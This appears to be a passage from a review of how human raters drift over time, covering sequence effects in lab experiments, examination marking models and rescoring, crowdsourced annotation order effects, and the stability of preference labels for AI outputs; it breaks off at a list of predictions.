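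Repeating a movement does not seem to fully explain the pull, even though selecting an arrow after each number would have interrupted the repetition. Kramer and Jones had already arranged the rating scale in a circle and returned the cursor to the centre after every answer, so that each number took the same effort, and the pull remained. When Huang and colleagues had people speak their ratings aloud, the pull became weaker but did not disappear.

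Movements may even have the opposite effect. In 2017, Pape and colleagues found that people who had just pressed a button on instruction tended to press the other one when they next judged a moving pattern of dots. In 2020, Zhang and Alais separated the choice from the button by randomly changing which button stood for which orientation of a striped pattern, and people again tended to avoid the button they had just pressed.

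If an interface randomly assigns outputs to the left and right, a rater's habit of alternating between buttons should not favour any particular quality in the outputs. But randomising the sides would not remove any effect of the previous decision itself. A rater who has just chosen the more cautious reply might be more inclined to choose caution again, wherever it appears on the screen. This would be a short-lived change in how much weight the rater gives to caution.

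Kramer and Pustelnik suggest that the pull may require people to make a real decision. The results with random numbers fit this idea, but they also fit the generous-spell explanation, since an assigned number doesn't depend on how generous a person feels. The experiment with places counts against generous spells as a complete explanation. If people had drifted towards higher numbers, a high temperature rating should have gone with a high attractiveness rating, and it didn't.

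Huang and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they alternated faces with ringtones. Ratings still moved toward the previous answer (assimilation) but no longer moved away from the previous item (contrast). The researchers took this as evidence that the contrast is perceptual, which is reasonable, because a ringtone should not change how a face looks. In the second test, they told people each item's value after they rated it. The contrast disappeared, while the assimilation only weakened. A perceptual account does not easily explain this result, because people had already looked at the face for three seconds when they learned its value, and it is not obvious why a number would undo sensory adaptation. People may instead have compared each face with a remembered impression of the last one, which the number could replace.

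### Two items on the screen

In most of these experiments, people judged one item at a time, whereas a preference rater usually sees both outputs at once. When Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987) showed people pairs of faces, ratings of the two faces in a pair moved towards each other, while ratings of the pair as a whole moved away from the previous pair.

If AI outputs behave similarly, the previous pair would often have no effect on a preference label. Seeing two excellent replies might make the next two seem worse, but under the Bradley–Terry model an equal fall in both scores cancels out. The pull within a pair does affect the label, because it narrows the gap between the scores. Suppose the outputs have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64, and the rater prefers the better output 65% of the time instead of 69%.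 This makes her labels less decisive, but it is drift only if the pull grows or fades over time.

The order in which a rater reads the outputs could also matter. When Kramer and Jones showed the previous and next faces on either side of the current one, or displayed all 100 faces at once, the next face had no detectable effect on the current rating, even though people could see it. They suggest that people have to judge an item before it can influence another. The first output a rater reads might therefore affect her judgement of the second more than the reverse.

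### Longer exposure and curves that move at will

If a few seconds can produce contrast, longer exposure might produce a stronger and more lasting change. Researchers have reported such changes, called aftereffects, for complex qualities, including the gender, identity and attractiveness of faces. For example, after looking at a woman's face for some time, people are more likely to call an ambiguous face male. These are called high-level aftereffects, to distinguish them from aftereffects of colour or motion. A lasting change in how menacing a reply seems would presumably be a high-level aftereffect too, or one at an even higher level.

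In the 2015 article *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?*, Katherine Storrs questioned the usual evidence, a shift in the psychometric function. This curve would move whether an ambiguous face looked more male or people had changed what they were willing to call male.

Researchers once had some reason to hope that the shape of the curve would help distinguish a change in appearance from a change in judgement. If a rater moves her threshold but cannot hold it steady, the variation in the threshold adds to the noise in her impressions. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is √2, about 1.41, and the curve becomes 29% less steep at its centre. A curve that shifted without flattening would then suggest a change in appearance.

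Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues tested this assumption in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* (2012). People judged the positions of dots, for example which way the middle one of three was out of line. When the researchers told them to favour one answer whenever they were unsure, the curve shifted but did not become significantly flatter. Misleading feedback had a similar effect. People can evidently adopt a new threshold and apply it about as steadily as their old one.

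A rater's curve for "harmful" could therefore shift between the first hour and the fourth, with the same slope, without any change in how replies seem to her. The experiment shows only that people can do this, because its observers were following instructions, whereas a rater may not know that her threshold has moved. The slope is still useful if it changes, since a flatter curve suggests noisier impressions or an unsteady threshold, and tiredness could cause either.

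A better test would use a task where a shifted threshold cannot produce the same responses as a change in appearance. In vision, adaptation confined to one part of the retina provides such a test, as with the colliding discs, but it has no counterpart for text.

### From seconds to hours

Xia and colleagues measured the pull of faces seen no more than six seconds earlier. Huang and colleagues' 160 trials took at most about 17 minutes. A preference rater may need two minutes to read one 500-word reply and may work all day. If the influence of an earlier item fades with time, most of it could be gone before she gives her next answer.

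The influence may instead fade with each new item, however long the item takes. It could then survive between replies, but it would still be brief. With Kramer and Jones's coefficient of 0.23, a rating one point too high raises the next by 0.23, the one after that by 0.05 and the third by 0.01. An influence that fades this quickly would not carry a mistake from the first hour into the fourth.

Contrast with the previous item does not build up in this model either. Suppose replies become three points milder, on average, after a new language model enters the queue. With a coefficient of −0.14, a borderline reply would then seem 0.42 points more harmful. That shift would be complete after a single mild reply, stay the same size while the new mix lasted and disappear once the old mix returned. It could explain why a rater flags more borderline replies after the language model changes, but not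 why the share she flags climbs steadily from 30% to 50% over four hours of similar material. A steady climb would require something that accumulates, such as the running totals in Wilson's model, tiredness or a gradual change of mind.

In special cases, perceptual adaptation can outlast a working day. In the McCollough effect, people who have looked at coloured stripes for a few minutes see faint colours on black and white stripes, sometimes for days. But the effect depends on the colour and orientation of the stripes, which have no counterpart in the meaning of a paragraph.

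## Drift in examination marking and text annotation

The laboratory experiments lasted minutes, and most used faces, dots or short sentences. Examination markers work for days or weeks, and researchers have long checked whether they keep to the same standard. Researchers who build language data sets have begun to check their annotators for the same thing. None of the raters in these studies compared AI outputs, but reading and judging hundreds of written answers is closer to that work than rating faces is.

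### A term for the rater's severity

Many examination researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the question and the severity of the rater. Suppose that rater j marks candidate n's answer to question i. The model compares the probability of each mark k with the probability of the mark just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

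Here θ is the candidate's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the difficulty of the step up to mark k. The basic model assumes that severity never changes. To allow for drift, researchers can add a rater-by-time term, γ, for each rater j in each period t:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijkt}}{P_{nij(k-1)t}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \gamma_{jt} - \tau_k$$

Suppose a borderline answer has a 70% chance of getting the higher of two marks in the morning. The right-hand side is then about 0.85. If the rater becomes stricter by 0.85 in the afternoon, the right-hand side falls to zero and the chance falls to 50%. The imaginary rater of AI outputs changed by the same amount between her first and fourth hours.

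The model can easily detect one rater who becomes stricter than her colleagues, provided their work overlaps. But as in Zhang and Esposito's model, a change that all the raters share looks like a change in the candidates. To tell the two changes apart, the board has to assign answers to morning and afternoon at random, or have some answers marked in both.

Even a well-measured γ doesn't explain the drift because, like signal detection theory, it cannot distinguish a change in how the text appears to the rater from a change in the rater's standard.

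*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes several ways in which individual raters can change. (This is Edward Wolfe, not the Wolfe who ran the melanoma experiment.) The table lists them, along with what the comparison model implies for someone choosing between two AI outputs.

| Type of drift | What changes in the marks | Expected effect on a choice between two outputs |
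|---|---|---|
| Primacy and recency | Severity early or late in the work | None if both scores move equally |
| Differential centrality and extremism | Use of middle or extreme marks | None if only the use of the scale changes, but weaker or stronger preferences if the outputs seem more or less alike |
| Practice and fatigue | Accuracy | More or less consistent choices |

Wolfe and his co-authors simulated marks to see how well Rasch methods detect each type of drift. The methods were useful for detecting changes in severity and scale use, especially when the effects were moderate or large. They were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue, and identified more than half of the affected raters only when the effect was very large. An examination board may therefore have many tired raters even if it finds no fatigue in its records with these methods.

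### What happens in real examinations

*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) reports that as scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature examination progressed, some raters' accuracy changed significantly, while others changed how they used the scale. Raters doing the same job under the same rules can evidently drift in different ways, so a single correction for all of them would not work.

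Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods of the Golden State Examination. The raters drifted towards the mean, possibly because they learned from one another or from their supervisors. Hoskens and Wilson gave feedback on severity to "table leaders", who interpreted it and passed it on, and planned to compare this with a control condition. The comparison failed, probably because information spread between the conditions through the table leaders.

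Chance can also produce some movement towards the mean. Suppose that raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.30 and that each estimate has an error of 0.15. A rater whose first estimate is 0.50 above average will then have an expected second estimate of 0.40, even if her severity has not changed, because part of her first estimate was probably error. A narrower range of severities across all raters would be better evidence of real convergence, since these errors occur in every period.

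Experience does not seem to prevent drift. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders who scored an English essay. The three groups had similar accuracy overall and similar changes in accuracy over time, but individual raters varied significantly. They suggested that this could be because particular raters respond differently to particular essays. If so, some apparent drift may come from the essays a rater received that day rather than from a change in the rater.

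Findings about rater effects can also depend on the statistical method. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, analysed marks from England's school examinations with several methods. With one model, they found that a rater's team had a small effect on the marking of geography answers, but with another method they found no team effect on the same questions.

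*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) is a much larger study of accuracy. It covers short written answers from English tests that about 1.7 million American schoolchildren took in 2017. Experts had already scored some of the answers, and the scoring system mixed these into the raters' ordinary work without identifying them. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to such answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The study measured accuracy as the absolute difference between the rater's score and the experts' score, and gave each rater a separate trend:

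$$y = \beta_0 + u_j + (\beta_1 + s_j)\,\text{days} + \text{effects of team, question and answer} + e$$

In this formula, y is the absolute difference, β₀ is its average on the first day, and β₁ is its average change per day. For rater j, u is the departure from β₀ and s is the departure from β₁. The last term, e, is the unexplained remainder.

The average difference was 0.163 on the first day and changed by less than 0.001 per day, so the raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate. The model fitted the data much better when raters could have different trends. Even so, stable differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation, compared with 22% for differences between answers. The study also reports large changes in individual accuracy from day to day. But its model fits a straight-line trend for each rater, so sudden jumps in the predicted values must come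 mainly from the answers and questions that rater scored.

The fact that accuracy did not change across the group is weaker evidence against drift than it seems, because an absolute difference does not show whether scores are too high or too low. Suppose a rater scores one answer in six a point too high in the first week and one in six a point too low in the last. Her average absolute difference is 0.17 in both weeks, although she has become a third of a point stricter on average.

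The study also does not follow raters through a working day, since it measures time in days. Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, by 0.012 points. Tiredness might explain this, especially if evening raters had already worked elsewhere, but so might differences between the people who choose each shift.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises a separate analysis, by the company's own staff, of whether scoring became more severe or more lenient on tests from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, while the scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe for some traits and moderately more lenient for others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on tests whose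 score ranges were 432 to 582 points wide.

The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in reassuring results, but the small effect is plausible. A student's final score combines many answers, and leniency on one trait can offset severity on another. A preference label often comes from one person who saw one pair once, so there are no other judgements to offset a shift in that person's standard. The finding also concerns three years of scoring by a large workforce, so it provides little evidence of how much one person's scoring changes within a day.

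### Marking old papers again

When a testing organisation reuses a test after a year or more, a higher average could mean that the candidates have improved or that the raters have become more lenient. Trend rescoring separates these possibilities. Current raters mark a sample of papers from the first occasion without seeing the old marks, and the organisation compares the two sets of marks. The papers have not changed, so any systematic difference comes from the scoring.

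A poorly chosen sample can easily suggest drift where there is none. Testing organisations may take equal numbers of papers from each original mark so that rare marks are represented. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the two usual statistics, the rate of exact agreement and a t-statistic comparing the average marks, can then be seriously misleading.

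Suppose that 80% of papers deserve to pass and that raters independently make the wrong decision on 10% of papers on each occasion. They would pass 74% of all papers both times. If the sample contains 100 papers that originally passed and 100 that failed, however, the current raters will pass about 88 of the original passes and 35 of the original fails, because many of those fails were mistakes. The pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to 61% even though nobody has become more lenient. Exact agreement is also lower in the sample, at 77%, than the 82% that the full set of papers would give.

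The organisation can correct these figures by weighting each group by its original share of the papers, 74% for passes and 26% for fails, which returns the pass rate to 74%. Donoghue and his co-authors warn that reweighting corrects the expected value of each statistic but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests will work. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) compared analyses for several sampling methods. Only the analysis that took the sampling design into account was effective, and it had good power to detect drift.

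A labelling company could make the same mistake with its own raters. Suppose it asks a rater to relabel some earlier replies, half of which she originally flagged as harmful. If she makes occasional mistakes and normally flags far fewer than half of all replies, she will probably flag fewer than half of these the second time and seem to have become more lenient.

Trend rescoring usually measures drift in a workforce, because different people may mark the papers on the second occasion. To measure drift in individual raters, the organisation has to give the old papers back to the people who first marked them.

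### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labels

Crowdsourced annotation resembles preference labelling more closely, since workers give quick judgements of short texts and often receive no feedback. An early study, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's label depended on the one before it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \eta$$

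Y is the worker's label, Gold is an expert's label or another reference value for the same item, and η is random noise. Labels move toward the previous label when β₁ is positive and away from it when β₁ is negative. Unlike the regression that Huang and colleagues used for faces, this one has no separate term for the previous item, so β₁ combines the effects of the previous item and the previous answer.

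In two of the data sets, workers chose between two answers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. β₁ was not significant in either task when all workers were included. When the researchers excluded workers who gave every item the same label, β₁ was negative in both tasks (−0.192 and −0.511). If a worker had a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false", these values would lower that chance after a "true" to 45% in the first task and 38% in the second.

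The negative values could reflect either contrast with the previous item or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even short sequences to be balanced. A worker who has just pressed "true" three times may feel that a "false" is due. This would be a response bias, because it has nothing to do with the item, but Mathur and colleagues could not distinguish it from contrast.

In a third task, workers scored machine translations from 0 to 100 on a sliding scale for how much of a reference translation's meaning they preserved. Each set contained 100 translations, and at least 15 workers scored each set. β₁ was positive, so a score tended to be higher when the previous one was higher. The researchers divided the workers into groups, partly by how consistently they scored repeated translations, and compared β₁ at different points in the task.

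| Part of the 100-item task | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

For good workers, a score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.044 standard deviations at the start and by 0.015 at the end. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were learning the task and settling on how to use the scale. This makes sense because the instructions gave no examples of what a score of 60 should mean. The rejected workers, who may not have been trying, did not improve.

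The decline is a change over time, but not a drift towards higher or lower scores. The researchers also checked whether a translation's position in the set affected its score, and found no significant effect. This is only limited evidence of stability, because they used the good workers' average score as the reference value and all the workers saw the translations in the same order. If everyone became stricter towards the end, the reference value would fall too and hide the change. Using repeated items to identify good workers may also have excluded some of those who drifted most.

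The fixed order also explains why averaging did not remove the effect of the previous translation. With one worker per translation, scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-quality translation than after a low-quality one. With the average of 15 workers, the difference was still 0.12. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because some are too high and others too low. But if all 15 workers see the same terrible translation just before the one they are scoring, it pulls all their scores in the same direction.

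Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order. A given translation then follows a bad one for some workers and a good one for others, so the effects of the preceding translation tend to cancel. Separate orders would also spread slow drift evenly across items, since each item would come early for some workers and late for others. But they would not restore the original standard. If all the workers become stricter during the session, the average score still falls, though by a similar amount for every item.

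Averaging does little for an individual preference label, because there are usually no other labels to average it with. Mathur and colleagues raise a similar concern about training automatic measures of translation quality on the scores given to single translations.

In a fourth task, people rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The good workers showed no significant sequence effect, possibly because six other ratings came between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, much as Pegors and colleagues separated attractiveness ratings with questions about hair. The data set may also have been too small to show an effect.

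### Fifty tweets in a fixed order

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for a trend in labels from 908 Americans, each of whom judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive".

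This drift is in the opposite direction to the imaginary rater's, which went from 30% to 50%. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause. Random answering cannot explain the hate speech result, because annotators initially applied that label to about a third of the tweets, and random yes-or-no answers would have pushed the rate up towards half. Tired annotators might instead have answered "no" whenever they noticed nothing obvious.

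Two other explanations fit just as well, because they also predict a gradual decline. Annotators who have read dozens of insults may find the next one less offensive, which would be perceptual adaptation. Or they may have decided that the early tweets were mild by the standards of the batch and saved the label for worse ones, which would be a criterion shift.

The study varied the labelling procedure, which might have helped to separate these explanations. Some annotators answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, while others went through all 50 tweets with one question and then again with the other. If fatigue were the main cause, the decline should have been clearest on the second pass. The second-pass decline was significant for annotators who judged hate speech last, but not for those who judged offensive language last. Only five of the ten combinations of label and procedure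 showed a significant decline, with no clear pattern.

The evidence for any decline may also be weak. Researchers put the tweets in random order, but all 15 people who labelled a batch saw the same order. Each tweet therefore appeared in only one position, and the later tweets may have been slightly milder by chance. Beck and colleagues mention failed randomisation as a possible explanation.

The reported standard errors are about as small as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, although the labels concern only 3,000 tweets. If the share of people who find a tweet offensive has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tweets, the standard error of the slope would be roughly 0.0004, instead of the reported 0.00016. The estimated decline of 0.0009 per position would then be just over two standard errors from zero, instead of more than five. A decline is still likely for offensive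 language, but it is less certain than it appears from the published figures.

### Hidden repeats across several days

A researcher can measure drift within a person by repeating some items without telling the annotator, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did in their study of "rather than". Each annotator saw 40 early items again in each of two batches. The first annotator's changes had no clear direction. The second gave 67 of the 80 items the same label both times. Most of the other 13 changed between "legitimate" and "unsure", and only two became "annoying".

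These repeats suggest that the second annotator was fairly stable within each batch, but the same annotator's rate for papers from 2026 jumped between the two batches, which came on different days. Each repeat came from the same batch as its original, so the repeats could not measure a change between days.

The evidence for the jump therefore comes from different items. In the first batch, 14 of 252 uses were marked annoying, compared with 40 of 400 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. If the change was real, prevalence-induced concept change is an unlikely cause. The second batch contained a larger share of 2026 papers, where both annotators found uses annoying more often, and a category should narrow when its members become more common.

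Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed a later set of items separately, and the results hint at how long the change lasted. The second annotator found only 5.0% of the 2026 uses in that set annoying, about the same as the 5.6% on the first day. The comparison is imperfect because the texts were new and some of the other items in the set came from GPT-written papers. Still, it does not support the idea that the annotator had permanently adopted a stricter standard. A temporary mood or a recent discussion of the first results would fit the figures better.

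The first annotator, by contrast, felt that the phrase became more annoying with repetition and began to notice patterns that had not stood out before, such as contrasts between abstract near-opposites. But their rate for 2026 papers was nearly the same in both batches (11.5% and 11.6%), then rose to 17.9% in the later set. All four of the 2019 uses they found annoying came from the second batch, which may be a small sign of growing sensitivity.

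The annotator's impression may have been wrong. Alternatively, the phrase may really have become more irritating to them, but they also came to require more irritation before pressing "annoying", a correction like the one Gao and colleagues inferred for faces. The labels fit both accounts, and the annotator's report is the only evidence that anything had changed during the first two batches.

### From the size of drift to its cause

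A good record can show when drift happened, who drifted and by how much, and it can rule out some causes. If raters mark the same papers again and their marks differ, new material cannot explain the difference. When rates jump between two days but stay flat within each day, the jump is hard to attribute to fatigue that builds up over a session. A fall in accuracy without a change in average severity suggests that judgements have become noisier, but either tiredness or confusion about the instructions could be the cause.

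Examination records almost never include a separate measure of how an answer came across to the rater, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish perceptual adaptation from a criterion shift. They are also poor evidence about changed values, because accuracy in these records usually means agreement with experts. A rater who has thought carefully and now disagrees with the official scores looks the same as one who has become careless in a consistent way. Examination boards have good reason to treat both as errors, since candidates deserve a common standard. In preference labelling, however, a developer may want to know about the considered disagreement.

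The size of drift in examination marking is also an unreliable guide to how much drift matters for preference labels. In the 2022 study of accuracy, raters had to match the experts on at least 70% of a test set before they could start, and supervisors monitored them afterwards. People who compare AI outputs under looser guidelines could drift more. But examination studies mostly measure severity, which often cancels out when a rater compares two outputs.

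Park's 2011 thesis, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring*, tracked raters month by month in a teacher certification test and a school writing test, and used simulations to see how drift affects the classification of candidates. It offers some evidence that changes in discrimination, which is how well a rater distinguishes better answers from worse ones, matter more than changes in severity, which had a minimal effect. Raters also need discrimination to choose between two outputs, so a labelling company that copied only the examination boards' checks on severity could miss the drift that affects its labels most.

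## What preference data sets show about rater stability

People who judge AI outputs often contradict themselves. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Published figures rarely show whether a contradiction like this is part of a steady change over time or comes from someone who never had a firm opinion.

### Similar prompts, different scores

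Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing data sets. In PRISM, people scored the replies they received in conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Both data sets contain scores for single items, which are not strictly preference labels.

The researchers paired prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. Pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

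The PRISM figure is uncertain. A robustness check with the same minimum similarity found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, which is hard to reconcile with 20%. In that check, the rate was about the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, so something other than the prompts must have caused most of the differences, probably the replies. Giving different scores to different replies is not inconsistent, and only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in the main analysis had both the same prompt and the same reply.

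In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the two prompts differed in harmfulness in four of these pairs. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it holds about its pupils. People scored the second 22.7 points higher on average. The percentages in the appendix imply that 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

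The other three pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

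If raters were merely unstable, some would score the first wording higher and others the second, and the averages would be similar. This happened with the app, but with the reactor the averages differed by 14.9 points. Even if individual differences had a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference in averages would be about four standard errors from zero. The first wording mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal. The raters were probably responding to a real difference between the prompts, although one person's scores of 100 and 0 are hard to defend.

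The app result is better evidence of instability, but it isn't conclusive. One rater might always distrust people who say they are studying security, while another always gives them the benefit of the doubt. Both would be stable, and their differences would cancel out. Ruling this out would require raters to rate the same prompt twice, which nobody in PluriHarms did.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

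| Type | What lies behind the score | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
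| Genuine preference | A real opinion that has not yet settled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated over time. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

Constructed preferences are the type most similar to changed weighting. The Kanye West answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have thought more about balance one time and evasiveness the other. Her scores will drift if evasiveness bothers her more and more as the day goes on, but they will only be noisy if her attention moves back and forth between the two. Scores can drift even when they reflect a non-attitude, because someone with no opinion about greetings can still gradually give lower scores.

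The researchers assigned the types by judging the content of each exchange, without asking the raters. They assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, which would explain why they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. Some of the repeats may also not have been equivalent. A model's "You're welcome" might deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad advice, and PRISM's raters had the whole conversation in mind.

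These 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The paper gives the size of the differences but does not analyse whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

### What happened when inconsistent raters were left out

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

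$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her scores chosen at random}}$$

The ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary within a topic, not whether she would give the same scores again. A rater who gives 80 to every prompt about self-harm, including a parent's question about warning signs, has a ratio of zero for that topic. Another who gives the parent's question 5 and a request for methods 95 has a high ratio, although she has probably read the prompts more carefully.

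The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those from the half with higher ratios. If both halves rated equally many prompts, leaving out the half with higher ratios would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is harder to trace. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups drawn only from the half with lower ratios, the more consistent raters, gave a different verdict on 17 prompts. Groups drawn only from the other half gave a different verdict on 11. These 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure comes from this total, leaving out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

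Leaving out any half of the raters would probably change some verdicts, because a majority among five raters can easily flip when they disagree. Removing a random half would show how many would change. The result suggests that the choice of raters affects which prompts count as harmful, but it provides no evidence that any rater changed over time.

### The same pairs three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a more direct test of stability, because ten of its participants repeated their judgements after three days and could not see their earlier answers. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on personal information about the participant and the other did not. The five-point scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

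| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more stable than weak ones, as expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. Some of the remaining 32% of answers may have been switches to "about the same" rather than reversals.

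An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with no drift at all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater doesn't always choose the output with the higher score. If she prefers A with a fixed probability p each time, and we ignore ties, the probability that she makes the same choice twice is

$$P(\text{same choice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For p = 0.80, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A rater with a fixed 80% preference for one reply in every pair would therefore disagree with herself about a third of the time. The rates for strong and weak preferences correspond to values of p of about 0.85 and 0.71.

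To find drift, a researcher has to look at the direction of the changes. Suppose all 24 changed answers were reversals. An even split, with 12 moving towards the personalised reply and 12 away from it, would look like noise. If 20 moved away from it, that would suggest drift, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 600 times. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to make this comparison on their hidden repeats.

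Even a clear direction of change would be hard to interpret in the memory study, because the questions came from the participants' own lives and their preferences could change with their needs. Someone who wanted detailed advice about a job interview on Monday may have less use for it on Thursday, once the interview is over.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, rate replies individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the same replies in pairs. An annotator's choice matched the one implied by their own ratings in 60% of cases, only slightly more than the 59% agreement between two different annotators who chose between the same pair. Direct contradictions, in which neither answer was a tie, were less common within a person (12%) than between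 people (19%).

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, but nobody repeated either format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement. A control group that made the same paired choices twice would show how much the format mattered.

Judgements of similarity may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average changes imply that the remaining ratings each moved by one point.

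In the comparison model, similarity is closer to how strongly the rater perceives a difference (g) than to how much the rater cares about it (w). If the same people gave stable similarity ratings but unstable preferences, changes in w would be a plausible explanation. These studies involved different people and replies, so they cannot be combined to test this.

### Raters who revise their criteria

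Some people change their standards knowingly, as in the "criteria drift" that *Who Validates the Validators?* describes. Participants in that study thought aloud as they designed their automatic checks, so the researchers had evidence of why the developers changed their standards, which a retest doesn't provide.

One developer who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing them. Both seem to have learned something about the task. This is changed judgement, and we don't need to assume that the outputs had come to look different to them.

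The changes may still have depended on which outputs the developers saw. The tool used each grade to update its estimates of which outputs were likely to be poor, then used those estimates to choose what to show next. A developer might therefore have tightened a criterion because they understood the task better or because they had seen a run of bad outputs. If outputs also narrow people's attention, as *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* suggests, seeing them may make people forget some concerns as well as discover new ones.

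Criteria drift may be less common among paid raters than among developers who design their own checks, because developers can change the rules while raters usually follow someone else's guidelines. Or it may be harder to see among raters because they reinterpret the guidelines without telling anyone.

### Distress as a possible cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift raters' preferences. Raters might read about abuse or suicide while comparing replies, or arrive already distressed from other work, such as content moderation. In the first case, preferences should change within a session as distressing prompts accumulate; in the second, they should depend on earlier assignments. Because raters often share employers and schedules, many could shift in the same direction, and checks of agreement between raters would miss it.

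The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

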